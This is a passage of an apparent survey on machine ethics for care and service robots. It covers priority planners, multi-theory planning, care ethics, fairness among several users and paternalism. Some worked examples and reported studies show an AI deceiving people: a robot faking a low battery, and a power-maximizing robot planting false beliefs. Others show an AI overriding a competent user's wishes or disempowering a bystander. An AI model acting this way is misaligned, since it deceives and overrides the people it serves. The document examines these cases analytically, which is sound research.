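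In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It also has two goals, to reach its destination and to avoid delay. A setting the researchers call the *degree of morality* determines where these goals rank among the values.

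| Degree of morality | Priority order | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, courtesy, delivery | Ask | Ask |
| 2 | Safety, delivery, courtesy | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Delivery, safety, courtesy | Horn | Horn |

Hospital staff could use option 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation and option 3 the rest of the time. Grandi and colleagues would exclude option 1, because it puts delivery ahead of safety.

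A priority order makes the robot's choices easy to explain. Whenever the planner prefers one plan to another, the preference comes from a single value or set of values, so the robot can report, for example, that it used the horn because the delivery was urgent and nobody was in danger. Comparing two plans is quick, but finding the best plan or establishing that no plan satisfies every value is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that both of these problems are PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary classical planning, and nobody knows a method for PSPACE-complete problems that stays fast as they grow.

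The approach works better for prohibitions than for beneficence. As Grandi and colleagues acknowledge, it has trouble with values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees, and recovery from a hip fracture is one of these. A designer could write "Ruth walks at least 20 metres today", but 19 metres would count as failure and 200 would count no more than 20.

A priority order also doesn't help with values of equal rank. Suppose "Ruth gets the tea she asked for" and "Ruth walks" share a rank. Fetching the tea satisfies only the first, and refusing may satisfy only the second, so the order doesn't determine which option the planner should select. If the designer ranks one value above the other, they are choosing an interpretation of beneficence.

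The model also assumes that the environment is known and that the effects of actions are certain. Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried it on a robot.

### Checking one plan against several principles

A designer doesn't have to settle on one principle before the robot makes a plan. In earlier work on machine ethics, principles usually applied to single actions, and Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended them to whole plans. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, check a plan against three principles:

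- *Deontology*: the plan contains no action that is bad in itself.
- *Utilitarianism*: the plan ends in a state at least as good as any other that the robot could reach.
- *Do no harm*: no action in the plan caused a bad fact that is still true at the end.

The designer decides which actions and facts are bad. Krarup and colleagues use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. If the designer counts neither pulling the lever nor leaving it alone as bad in itself, both satisfy deontology. Only pulling the lever satisfies utilitarianism, and only leaving it alone satisfies "do no harm".

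In the tea case, the lie about the battery fails the deontological test if the designer has marked lying as bad. It still passes the harm test if the model contains no bad fact that the lie causes. The harm test counts only actions as causes, which conflicts with Hutler and colleagues' view of harm, so a robot that never leaves its charging dock always passes.

The utilitarian test has the opposite fault because it is too demanding. If a clean kitchen has any positive value and the robot could have cleaned it, merely bringing Ruth her tea is impermissible.

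The system can also explain its verdicts. Suppose Ruth asks why the robot fetched the tea rather than offering her a walk. The system adds the walk as a constraint and looks for a plan that includes it and satisfies the principle she asked about. If it finds one, it compares that plan with the original. If not, it drops the principle, plans again and explains why the alternative is impermissible. She can then ask the same question about another principle.

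Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations on 300 people and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem, with a reason based on one of the three principles. They then predicted the robot's verdict on a different dilemma, where a man can save five people only by pushing someone off a bridge. Those who had read the utilitarian reason were more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing, so people had learned something from a single explanation about how the robot would judge a new case. Explanations that also discussed the alternative action were not significantly better.

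These were two famous dilemmas with one decision each, while a plan for an afternoon of care has many more steps. People can also understand a robot's principle and still reject it. When the three tests disagree, the system explains each verdict and lets the user choose.

### Planning while designers disagree

A robot that works alone often can't wait for someone to make that choice. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds the disagreement into the planning problem. Its Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process keeps the states, actions and probabilities of an ordinary Markov decision process but replaces the single reward with several moral theories. One theory might add up benefits and harms, while another records only whether the robot broke a rule. Stakeholders, such as owners, regulators and the people affected, choose the theories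 and rank them, and ties are allowed.

When theories tie, the planner uses a version of *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. One imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes and asks whether it was right, given what one knew at the time. In one example, a company can make beauty products or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and fails, it has nothing to regret, because it accepted that risk for a good reason, but if it chooses beauty products, it can regret missing the chance to save lives.

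In the planner, an outcome of one policy counts against that policy, under a given theory, if another policy meets two conditions:

- It could have led to an outcome that is better according to the theory.
- It had the better prospects according to the theory when the robot made the decision.

For each theory, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that count against a policy. The total over all the theories is the policy's *non-acceptability*, and the planner picks the policy with the lowest total.

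### The lost insulin

Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His next delivery comes in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so he survives with a probability of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin now, there are four possible outcomes:

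| Outcome of stealing | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The expected utility of stealing is 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. For waiting, it is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, while an absolute rule against theft favours waiting. If the stakeholders rank one theory above the other, the planner follows the higher-ranked one.

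Suppose they rank utilitarianism and the rule equally, and the planner compares only stealing at once with waiting throughout. Waiting never breaks the rule, but if Hal waits and dies, the outcome counts against waiting under utilitarianism, because stealing had better prospects and might have saved both of them. This gives waiting a non-acceptability of 0.84. Stealing is acceptable under utilitarianism even if both of them die, because its prospects were better. But every outcome of stealing breaks the rule, so its non-acceptability is 1, and the planner selects waiting.

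Kolker and colleagues ran their experiments on a more detailed version and got the opposite answer. In this version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, he may be arrested on the way, and he has to search Carla's house. The researchers also treated Hal's well-being and Carla's as separate theories. When they ranked the two equally, the planner chose to steal, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When they added the absolute rule at the same rank, the planner still chose to steal, but non-acceptability rose to 0.237. With a rule that allows theft if Hal pays for the insulin, he left as much money as he could, and non-acceptability was 0.147.

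The absolute rule adds 0.128, which matches the chance that Hal survives two ten-minute steps and avoids arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8), and so lives long enough to steal anything. In the short version, stealing raises his chance of survival from 16% to 75%, but the planner recommends waiting. In the detailed version, stealing gives him only about a 13% chance, but the planner recommends it. Stealing is penalized less in the detailed version because the theft will probably never happen, so the plan seldom breaks the rule.

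The measure depends on how often an outcome is open to objection under a theory, but not on how serious the objection is. A theft that is open to objection under one theory adds as much to the measure as an equally probable death that is open to objection under another.

Ranking the theories avoids this but makes the planner's choices extreme. If Hal's life ranks above Carla's, any chance of saving him justifies a risk to her. If hers ranks above his, he has to stay at home, because he may not expose her to any risk.

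### The tea case: a compromise loses

The same method can handle a disagreement about beneficence. Suppose one person on the design team cares only about Ruth's request, another about her comfort and a third about her health, and they agree to treat the three columns of the tea case as theories of equal rank.

The planner first removes any option that another option beats on at least one theory and matches or beats on the rest. This removes C, the open refusal, before the planner considers any objections, because the lie in D is better for her comfort and equal on the other two theories. Each remaining option has one certain outcome, so every theory that prefers another option adds 1 to the total against it.

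| Option | Theories that prefer another option | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| A. Fetch the tea | Health | **1** |
| B. Offer to walk with her | Request, comfort, health | 3 |
| D. Pretend the battery is low | Request, comfort | 2 |

The robot fetches the tea. The offer to walk with her ranks last, behind even the lie, because it isn't the best option under any single theory. Yet its scores for request and comfort are each only 1 point below those for fetching, and its health score is 3 points higher. Three people who disagreed about Ruth's afternoon might well settle on the offer for that reason.

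The result also depends on how the team divides its theories. If the team splits health into a stronger hip and better balance, and each gives the same scores that health did, A's total rises to 2 and ties with the lie.

Kolker and colleagues also allow for ordinary goals and costs. They worry that a system might keep doing good and never finish its job, like an investment program that donates to charity until the business is bankrupt. They therefore limit the costs the system may incur before it reaches its goal. Their test problem had 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took less than a tenth of a second. But the number of ways events can unfold may grow exponentially, and they recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

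### The care-ethics objection

All these systems evaluate a plan by its results or by the rules it breaks. Van Wynsberghe (2016), in *Service robots, care ethics, and design*, starts instead from *care ethics*, which begins with the relationships, roles and responsibilities of the people involved in a practice such as feeding, bathing or lifting someone. She looks for four moral elements in that practice: attentiveness to a person's needs, responsibility for meeting them, competence in doing so, and responsiveness to how the person receives the help. An activity counts as a care practice only if it responds to someone's needs and meets them through interaction between the giver and the receiver, with the receiver taking an active part.

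Two robots might bring Ruth the same tea at the same time. One puts the cup on the table and leaves. The other notices that she winces as she reaches for it, moves the cup closer and waits to see whether that helps. The tea case gives both robots the same scores. Its scores for the offer to walk with her also don't depend on how the robot reacts to her answer.

A designer can fix part of this. The state could include whether the cup is within easy reach, and a temporal-logic value could require the robot to wait for Ruth's reply. A vision-language model might detect the wince even if nobody had listed it. But attentiveness includes picking up needs that nobody foresaw. Tomorrow Ruth may reach the cup easily but be upset about a phone call from her sister, and the planner can act on such a need only if something adds it to the planner's model.

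Van Wynsberghe also asks how a robot affects the people who give care, since they become good at it through practice. If the robot brings tea every afternoon, Ruth's grandson may stop coming round to make it. He would then have fewer chances to learn what she needs, and a score for Ruth's comfort this afternoon would not reflect this.

These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but they don't settle what the robot should do when Ruth wants to sit and her physiotherapist wants her to walk. An attentive carer could side with either of them. Van Wynsberghe accepts that someone still has to weigh consequences and duties. She presents care ethics as a starting point for designers rather than an equation for the robot's software. In her method, *care-centred value sensitive design*, ethicists and engineers first study a care practice as it actually happens, including its faults. They describe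 who does what and how the four elements appear, then repeat the analysis with the robot added and base their recommendations on the comparison.

### Building care into navigation

In *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft thesis, Landuyt (2026) tried to use this method inside a robotics company. The task was to develop navigation software for Tiago, a mobile robot made by PAL Robotics, so that the robot would respect people's personal space and social cues. Landuyt argues that engineers who neglect care values usually want to include them but lack the practical tools.

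Interviews with 19 robotics engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups understood the same care values differently. Landuyt calls this a *semantic gap*, and it was one of three barriers the work ran into. His remedy was a hierarchy that links each value to technical constraints, so both groups could see what a word like "attentiveness" would require of the robot.

When the team began to write the navigation software, it found that van Wynsberghe's steps do not cover technical development. Landuyt calls this a *normative void*. During development, engineers make many trade-offs that affect people, such as speed against distance, and may treat them as default settings. He added a standard engineering process in which the team records these trade-offs as ethical decisions.

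The last barrier, *contextual instability*, appeared when 20 care receivers, caregivers and managers evaluated the robot. The same behaviour drew different value judgements in different care settings. This supports van Wynsberghe's insistence on studying each practice, and is evidence against the idea that one translation of care values into constraints will work everywhere.

The thesis partly answers the objection by showing that a team can turn some care values into constraints that navigation software can use, and can record its choices along the way. The participating engineers reported that the tools helped them put their unspoken knowledge into a formal process. This feedback comes from one company and doesn't measure whether anyone received better care. With constraints like these, a robot could keep the distance that most residents of one nursing home prefer, but someone would still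 have to notice that a particular resident wants it closer today and change the setting.

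## Whose good counts when help affects several people?

Most of the planners described so far serve one person. In a nursing home corridor, a robot that waits where one resident likes it may block another's door. The planner can serve its user and ignore everyone else, add up the good of everyone affected, put the worst-off person first, or let the people affected decide among themselves.

Suppose that Omar, who lives across the corridor from Ruth, asks her robot to help him look for his hearing aid just as she is waiting for her tea. These scores for how well each of them does are invented:

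| What the robot does | Ruth | Omar | Sum | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with Ruth until she has finished her tea | **10** | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Bring Ruth's tea, then go to Omar | 8 | 4 | **12** | 4 | **32** |
| Go to Omar first | 5 | 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 |

A robot that serves only Ruth stays with her. One that maximizes the total score brings her tea and then goes to Omar, and one that puts the worst-off person first goes straight to Omar. One reason to serve Ruth alone is that she may be paying for the robot and counting on it. Another is that the robot knows far more about her than about Omar. But if it brought her tea and then went to Omar instead of staying with her, he would gain 3 points and she would lose only 2.

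### Adding up, or putting the worst off first

A planner that already adds up rewards can easily add them across people. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an AI system that acts for several people, each of whom discounts the future at their own rate, and defines social welfare as the sum of their discounted payoffs. A designer can give one person priority by multiplying that person's rewards by a larger weight.

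Maximizing the sum of people's welfare can leave a minority with nothing. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) gives the example of two groups, 99% and 1% of the population, that want completely different things. The system with the highest total welfare fits the majority perfectly and harms the minority. The paper adds a constraint that every group must gain something from the system, which usually lowers total welfare.

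The *leximin* rule puts the worst off first. As *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines it, the rule makes the smallest expected score as large as possible, then, among the options that tie, does the same for the second smallest, and so on. *Fair navigation planning* (2020) includes a worst-off rule among several that a humanitarian robot could use to choose its route. The rule can leave everybody else much worse off. If going to Omar first raised his score from 4 to only 4.1, the robot would still do it, even if Ruth lost 3 points. The weighted sum in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) is a compromise that gives gains to disadvantaged people extra weight but not absolute priority.

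John Rawls made the worst-off rule famous, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that his principle applies to primary goods, not utilities. Primary goods are things people need whatever they want from life, such as rights, opportunities and income. A designer who followed Rawls closely would therefore ask who has the fewest opportunities, and that might not be the person who is least happy at the moment.

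All these rules assume something about how Omar's scores compare with Ruth's. If someone doubles all of Omar's scores, the worst-off rule switches to bringing Ruth's tea first, since the lower score is then 8. If someone halves them, staying with Ruth has the higher sum, 10.5 to 10. Adding the scores therefore assumes that a point for Omar is worth as much as a point for Ruth, while the worst-off rule assumes that Omar and Ruth are doing equally well when each has a score of 5.

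Doubling or halving all of Omar's scores doesn't change the ranking given by the product in the last column, which economists call Nash welfare. Adding 20 points to each of his scores does change it, and the product then favours staying with Ruth. Each person's zero therefore has to represent something meaningful, such as how well they would do without any help.

Sometimes a robot can do better on the sum, the worst-off users and the product at once. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) sorts users into small groups with similar preferences and learns a reward for each group. In simulations, this tended to do better on all three measures than learning one reward for everybody. It helps when the robot can behave differently with different people, but not when Ruth and Omar both want the robot at four o'clock.

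### Can the people affected settle it?

If a robot learns what several people want and maximises the total, each person has a reason to exaggerate. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people, with a robot that maximises the sum of their payoffs. Gibbard's theorem implies, roughly, that any method of group decision with three or more possible outcomes and no dictator sometimes rewards people for misstating what they want. The paper gets around this by having people work for themselves first while the robot watches. If they have to earn a large enough share of their rewards by their own actions, they lose too much by pretending, so their work reveals what they want. This is a problem for care robots, because the people who most need one are often the least able to do things for themselves.

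Another approach, described in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), treats users' preferences as arguments for or against an option. An algorithm weighs the arguments and chooses an option.

Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, have the robot conduct a negotiation internally, on behalf of both people. In their example, a robot in a shopping mall is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and is in a hurry, to the bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the pharmacy. Both have used an app to rank from 1 to 5 how much precedence different people should get:

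| Give precedence to people who | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| have a small child with them | 4 | 5 |
| are elderly | 2 | 4 |
| are disabled | 2 | 3 |
| are in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| have a health condition | 5 | 3 |
| are anxious in crowds | 3 | 1 |

The robot makes offers for each person in turn, and with each offer it discloses one more fact about that person. The other person accepts if, by their own ranking, the facts disclosed so far outweigh all the facts about themselves.

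Bob interrupted, so the robot starts with his offer and discloses his age. By Alice's ranks, his age is worth 2, while her child and her hurry are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so she doesn't yield. The robot then makes an offer for Alice and discloses the child. By Bob's ranks, the child is worth 5 and his own age 4, so he yields and the robot carries on to the bathroom. Alice and Bob learn nothing about each other, because the whole exchange takes place inside the robot.

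The order in which the robot discloses facts can change who gets it. If it had disclosed Alice's hurry first, it would have scored only 3 against Bob's 4. Bob has nothing further to disclose, so by the published rule the negotiation would end without agreement, and the robot would use a default such as first come, first served. Alice would still keep the robot, since she had it first. But if the robot had been guiding Bob when Alice interrupted, disclosing the child first would get her the robot, while disclosing the hurry first would leave it with Bob, even though the two facts together are worth 8 by Bob's own ranks.

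Reichert and colleagues tested the method on ten invented users with a simulated Tiago, the same model of robot as in Landuyt's thesis. For each of the 45 pairs, they worked out by hand what the robot should do when either person interrupted the other. The robot's decision matched theirs in all 90 cases, and for each pair it didn't depend on who had interrupted. A decision took between about 1 and 1.6 seconds, including about 1 second to load the second user's data. Because the expected answers came from the same profiles the robot used, the match shows that the software applies the method correctly, but it doesn't show whether Alice and Bob would think the decision fair.

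The method avoids comparing Alice's good with Bob's directly. Each of them judges both claims by their own ranks, so it doesn't matter whether Alice's 5 means the same as Bob's. But the robot adds ranks as if they measured amounts. By Alice's ranks, a hurried man who dislikes crowds scores 3 + 3 = 6 and goes ahead of a woman with a health condition, who scores 5, although Alice ranked health conditions highest. The scores also describe the people more than their errands. Bob might want cough sweets from the pharmacy or need heart medicine, and the robot can account for the difference only if one of his declared conditions reflects it.

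People can also influence the result through the ranks they choose. If Bob gives old age a 5 and everything else a 1, then Alice's child and hurry add up to only 2, and he never yields to her. Reichert and colleagues note that a user's ranks apply to everyone and so don't favour that user as such, but Bob can choose his ranks knowing that he is elderly. The robot would check some claims, for instance by scanning a boarding pass, but the researchers leave fully strategic behaviour to later work. They also haven't settled how to combine the results when more than two people want the robot.

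The robot could ask Alice whether Bob may go first. Reichert and colleagues cite user studies in which people accepted an interruption more readily when it benefited someone else. But asking might reveal something about Bob, which the internal negotiation avoids.

### Helping a stranger on the way

Sometimes nobody has time to negotiate. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, consider a rescue vehicle that a user has sent to fetch one particular victim, and that comes across others on the way. They tested five designs, all in a simulation on a grid, with no physical robot and no real people:

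- The *amoral* design goes after the assigned victim and ignores everything else.
- The *utilitarian* design also picks up other victims nearby if that raises its utility score.
- The *deontic* design rescues only the assigned victim and avoids hazard zones, such as areas on fire.
- The *utilitarian-deontic* design picks up others and avoids hazard zones.
- The *dutiful* design does the same, but only makes a detour if it can still reach the assigned victim in time.

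The utility score is

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The first three terms count victims who have reached safety, victims on board and victims who have died. Every victim has the same weight, regardless of who assigned which rescue. The dutiful design keeps this formula and adds a constraint called *CanStillSucceed*. The assigned victim gets priority because the vehicle has accepted the task, not because her life has more weight in the formula.

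Each of the 1,000 random scenarios had a 20-by-20 grid, five victims and five hazard zones. The vehicle could carry two people and had 45 units of time to reach each victim. In one condition, entering a hazard cell took six units of time instead of one. In the other, it took no extra time but still counted as breaking a rule. The table shows how often the vehicle completed the assigned rescue.

| Design | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no time |
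|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Well below the dutiful design | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

The dutiful design kept its commitment about as often as the deontic design and also rescued other people. When hazards caused no delay, it saved an average of 1.54 victims per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic design, which had no such commitment.

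The utilitarian designs went wrong by calculating utility only up to the moment when the stranger was on board, not by adding up lives. Picking up someone four cells away adds 50 for carrying them and subtracts 4 for time, a gain of 46. If the detour means that the assigned victim will die later, the calculation leaves out the loss of 100. A planner that added up lives to the end of the mission would have declined many of these detours.

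The results also show how much harm the rule against entering hazard zones can do. When hazards caused no delay, the amoral design completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic design failed in about 189 of the 1,000 scenarios. In that condition, unlike in a real fire, the hazard zones posed no danger to anyone, so the rule led to victims' deaths and protected nobody.

In the simulation, both the assigned task and the detour save a life. A service robot's tasks are usually less important. Suppose Ruth wants her tea before the physiotherapist arrives in five minutes, and the robot finds Omar on the floor of the corridor. If stopping for him would make the tea late, a robot that applied the commitment rule literally would go past him. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues say that other settings would need their own rules. At home, the designer would have to say which tasks are important enough to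 justify not helping a stranger.

### People who never asked for a robot

A robot can also harm people by getting in their way while it helps its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures this with empowerment, the influence that a person's actions have on what happens next. In a simulation, a user and a bystander move towards their own goals on a 5-by-5 grid where boxes block some paths. An assistant learns to help the user, either by maximising the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. The researchers count the bystander as *disempowered* if she has less empowerment than she would with an assistant that acted at random.

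They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence.

| What the assistant can do | It maximises the user's empowerment | It infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

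The assistant's objective gave the bystander no weight, though it also gave the assistant no reason to harm her. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant left the box there because freeing her would not have helped the user.

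More capable assistants weren't always worse. The researchers suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without blocking anybody else. They also think the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated her movements as noise. The assistant that maximised empowerment already assumed she would move at random, so it gained less from stopping her. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them separately.

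The researchers tested one remedy, maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of the 110 new layouts they used. The new objective increased her empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. With it, the bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer.

Measuring the harm only requires comparing the bystander's empowerment under one assistant with her own empowerment under another. The remedy involves comparing different people, because it values a bit of empowerment for the user the same as a bit for the bystander. The researchers say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander can do, which is hard in a busy corridor.

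### Combining power without simply adding it

Heitzig and Potham design their objective for several people from the start. They first calculate each person's power *I*, in bits, from the goals that the person could achieve. They then combine everyone's power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The sum runs over all the people affected, and ξ is a number above 0 that sets how strongly the robot favours those with little power. When ξ is 1 and a person can achieve any of *k* goals for certain, 2^(−*I*) is 1/*k*. The robot then tries to minimise the total of these fractions.

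Suppose Ruth can achieve eight goals and Omar two, so the total is 1/8 + 1/2 = 0.625. The robot can give Ruth eight more goals or Omar one more. Helping Ruth lowers the total to 1/16 + 1/2, or about 0.56. Helping Omar lowers it to 1/8 + 1/3, or about 0.46, so the robot helps Omar. If it had added their bits instead, it would have helped Ruth, because helping her gives 4 + 1 = 5 bits and helping Omar gives about 3 + 1.6 = 4.6.

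Heitzig and Potham reject plain addition because it conflicts with their requirements for the objective. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement, but it leaves a sum of bits unchanged. Adding an all-powerful person to the population should make no difference, but it would make the sum infinite. They prove that these requirements, along with some more technical ones, lead to the formula above. One person's power still adds up across unrelated parts of their life, but they show that the same can't also be true of a group's power.

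The formula also protects a person's last choice. If Ruth and Omar have two options each, the total is 1. Taking away one of Omar's options raises his fraction to 1. Ruth's fraction stays above zero however many options the robot gives her, so the total stays above 1 and her gain can't make up for his loss. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), a forerunner of the proposal, states that when people have many options, taking one from someone requires giving at least two more to somebody with the same number, or at least five more to somebody with twice as many.

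The protection can fail when more people are involved. With ξ = 1 and three people who have two options each, the total is 1.5. If the robot leaves Omar with one option and gives the other two people five each, the total falls to 1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4, which counts as an improvement. A larger ξ prevents this. With ξ = 2, no gain to three other people who start with two options each can make up for the loss of Omar's last choice, and with ξ = 3, the same holds for seven other people. Heitzig and Potham admit that so much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it with the idea that individuals have certain minimal rights.

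Comparing people is easier here than with happiness, because everyone's chance of achieving a goal runs from 0 to 1, so nobody gets a larger share by having unusually intense feelings. But the comparison still assumes that all goals matter equally, whoever has them. Suppose the list of goals includes eight kinds of tea, and Ruth can get all eight but nothing else. Omar can do only four things, but they include leaving the building and seeing his family. Ruth would count as more powerful, so the robot would give priority to Omar.

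Heitzig and Potham also foresee that the robot might do things many people would object to, such as giving two neighbours false beliefs about each other if that made them cooperate and so achieve more of their goals. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for such deception.

They mention a less ambitious use of the measure, as a constraint. The robot would assist its user, but only through actions that aren't expected to reduce people's combined power in the long run. Ruth's robot could then work for her, but it couldn't block Omar's door whenever that suited her. Omar might still lose some options if other people gained enough, and whoever sets ξ decides how much is enough.

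## When may a robot act against a person's wishes for their own good?

When Ruth's robot blocks Omar's door, Omar can complain that it harmed him to help someone else. If the robot pretended that its battery was low, Ruth could complain that it deceived her for her own good. She has decision-making capacity, and staying in her chair puts nobody else at risk.

### Soft and hard paternalism

John Stuart Mill opposed most interference with people for their own good. But he thought that if a man is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers now call this *soft paternalism*, which covers interfering with choices that people make without knowing the relevant facts or without the capacity to decide. *Hard paternalism* overrides a choice that is both informed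 and competent, such as the man's decision to cross after hearing that the bridge is unsafe.

Soft paternalism is easier to defend because it plausibly gives people what they would have chosen, but it justifies interfering only until the person is informed. If Ruth reaches for a mug of descaler, thinking it is tea, her robot may move the mug out of reach until it has told her what is in it. Most household decisions leave plenty of time to inform her, so her ignorance rarely justifies doing more. The robot's designer may still be tempted to classify every choice that is bad for her as uninformed, which would merely relabel hard paternalism as soft.

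### Capacity for one decision at a time

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, makes it harder to override a person's wishes for their own good. Carers must presume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise, and they must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. A man with dementia may be able to choose his lunch but not decide whether to sell his house, and he may be able to make a decision in the morning that he can't make when he is tired.

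The Act forbids treating a person as incapable "merely because he makes an unwise decision". A robot that reasons with probabilities could easily break this rule. Suppose that 10% of a care home's residents lack capacity to decide about a certain tablet, and that 80% of those residents refuse it, compared with 10% of the others. When a resident refuses, the probability that he lacks capacity rises from 10% to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or about 47%. The calculation is correct, but if the robot overrode him because of it, his refusal would be the only evidence that he lacked capacity.

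The refusal can still be a reason to find out more. The robot could explain the tablet again, wait for a better time of day, or ask somebody qualified to assess him. Even if he turns out to lack capacity, the Act requires carers to act in his best interests, not simply do whatever would make him healthiest. They have to take his wishes and feelings into account and consider whether a less restrictive option would do.

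### How far should autonomy outrank safety?

Most disagreement concerns people like Ruth, whose capacity nobody doubts. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) developed a framework of six values for a home robot called Care-O-bot: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They define autonomy as setting one's own goals and choosing the means, and independence as carrying out those goals without anyone else's permission, help or money. By these definitions, Ruth is fully autonomous when she has the robot fetch her tea, even though she depends on the robot.

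Sorell and Draper's best argument for giving autonomy priority is that older people are adults. A forgetful 40-year-old, or one who can't walk after an accident, keeps the right to run her own life and make her own mistakes. An 80-year-old should have less freedom only if something about being 80 makes her less able to decide, and stiff joints don't. So if she would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, the robot should let her. Sorell and Draper suggest that she should be able to switch off its prompts about the frame. She might also decide what counts as an emergency, with sensors alerting her, rather than a remote monitoring centre, to an overflowing bath or a missed tablet.

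In Sorell and Draper's framework, autonomy doesn't always take priority. They discuss an example from other researchers in which someone orders a lifting robot to drop them from a balcony. They would program the robot to disobey, since it couldn't normally tell whether the request was competent. That is a soft-paternalist reason, and on its own it would also justify refusing a request for tea, because the robot can't be sure that request is competent either. The difference must be how much harm would follow if the request weren't competent. Sorell and Draper therefore let the robot override autonomy to prevent major harm but not minor harm. They admit that a fall that is minor at 45 may be major at 90, and they want the threshold to stay high so that safety rules don't take away older people's freedom. They don't say exactly where it lies. They think a robot should not normally report on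 its user without permission, but should sometimes report a fall even if she objects.

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, conclude that carers can limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. One of their invented cases is Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers. She likes the robot's reminders to take her antibiotics, but she resists its efforts to get her moving and isn't honest with her nurse about how little she moves. If the ulcers get worse, she may lose far more freedom than she would through a few weeks of pestering. The strength of this argument is that it appeals to her own future freedom, which Marie presumably values, so she needn't accept anybody else's idea of a good life.

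This argument has no obvious limit, though, because almost anything that keeps people healthy, even locking up their biscuits, also protects their later autonomy. It would need limits on how long the interference lasts and how severe it is. As one safeguard, Jenkins and Draper ask the people involved to negotiate the terms of the robot's use in advance. They also suggest that an older person could decide beforehand what happens to information about them, and revisit those decisions periodically.

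The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further and defends hard paternalism. She argues that people predictably choose bad means to their own ends because they are biased and short-sighted, and that it can be right to stop them when the interference works and its benefits exceed its costs. Ruth wants to recover, and spending the afternoon in a chair is a poor way to do it. Respecting that choice may leave her with a result she will regret. This seems the strongest reply to the view that respecting a person means only respecting their choices. But the argument requires whoever interferes to know Ruth's ends and what will serve them, and robots are weak at both.

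Carers' interests offer another reason to restrict risky choices. In another of Jenkins and Draper's cases, Louis falls regularly and doesn't let the robot tell his family. After one fall he lay on the floor for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to look after him. Reporting the next fall to spare them this work would not be paternalism, because it would be for their good rather than his. Sorell and Draper consider whether people should have less freedom to take risks the more they depend on others. They put the burden of proof on the carers, but their framework covers only people with moderate physical disabilities and almost no cognitive impairment, so it leaves out the hardest conflicts.

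### MedEthEx: learning when to accept a refusal

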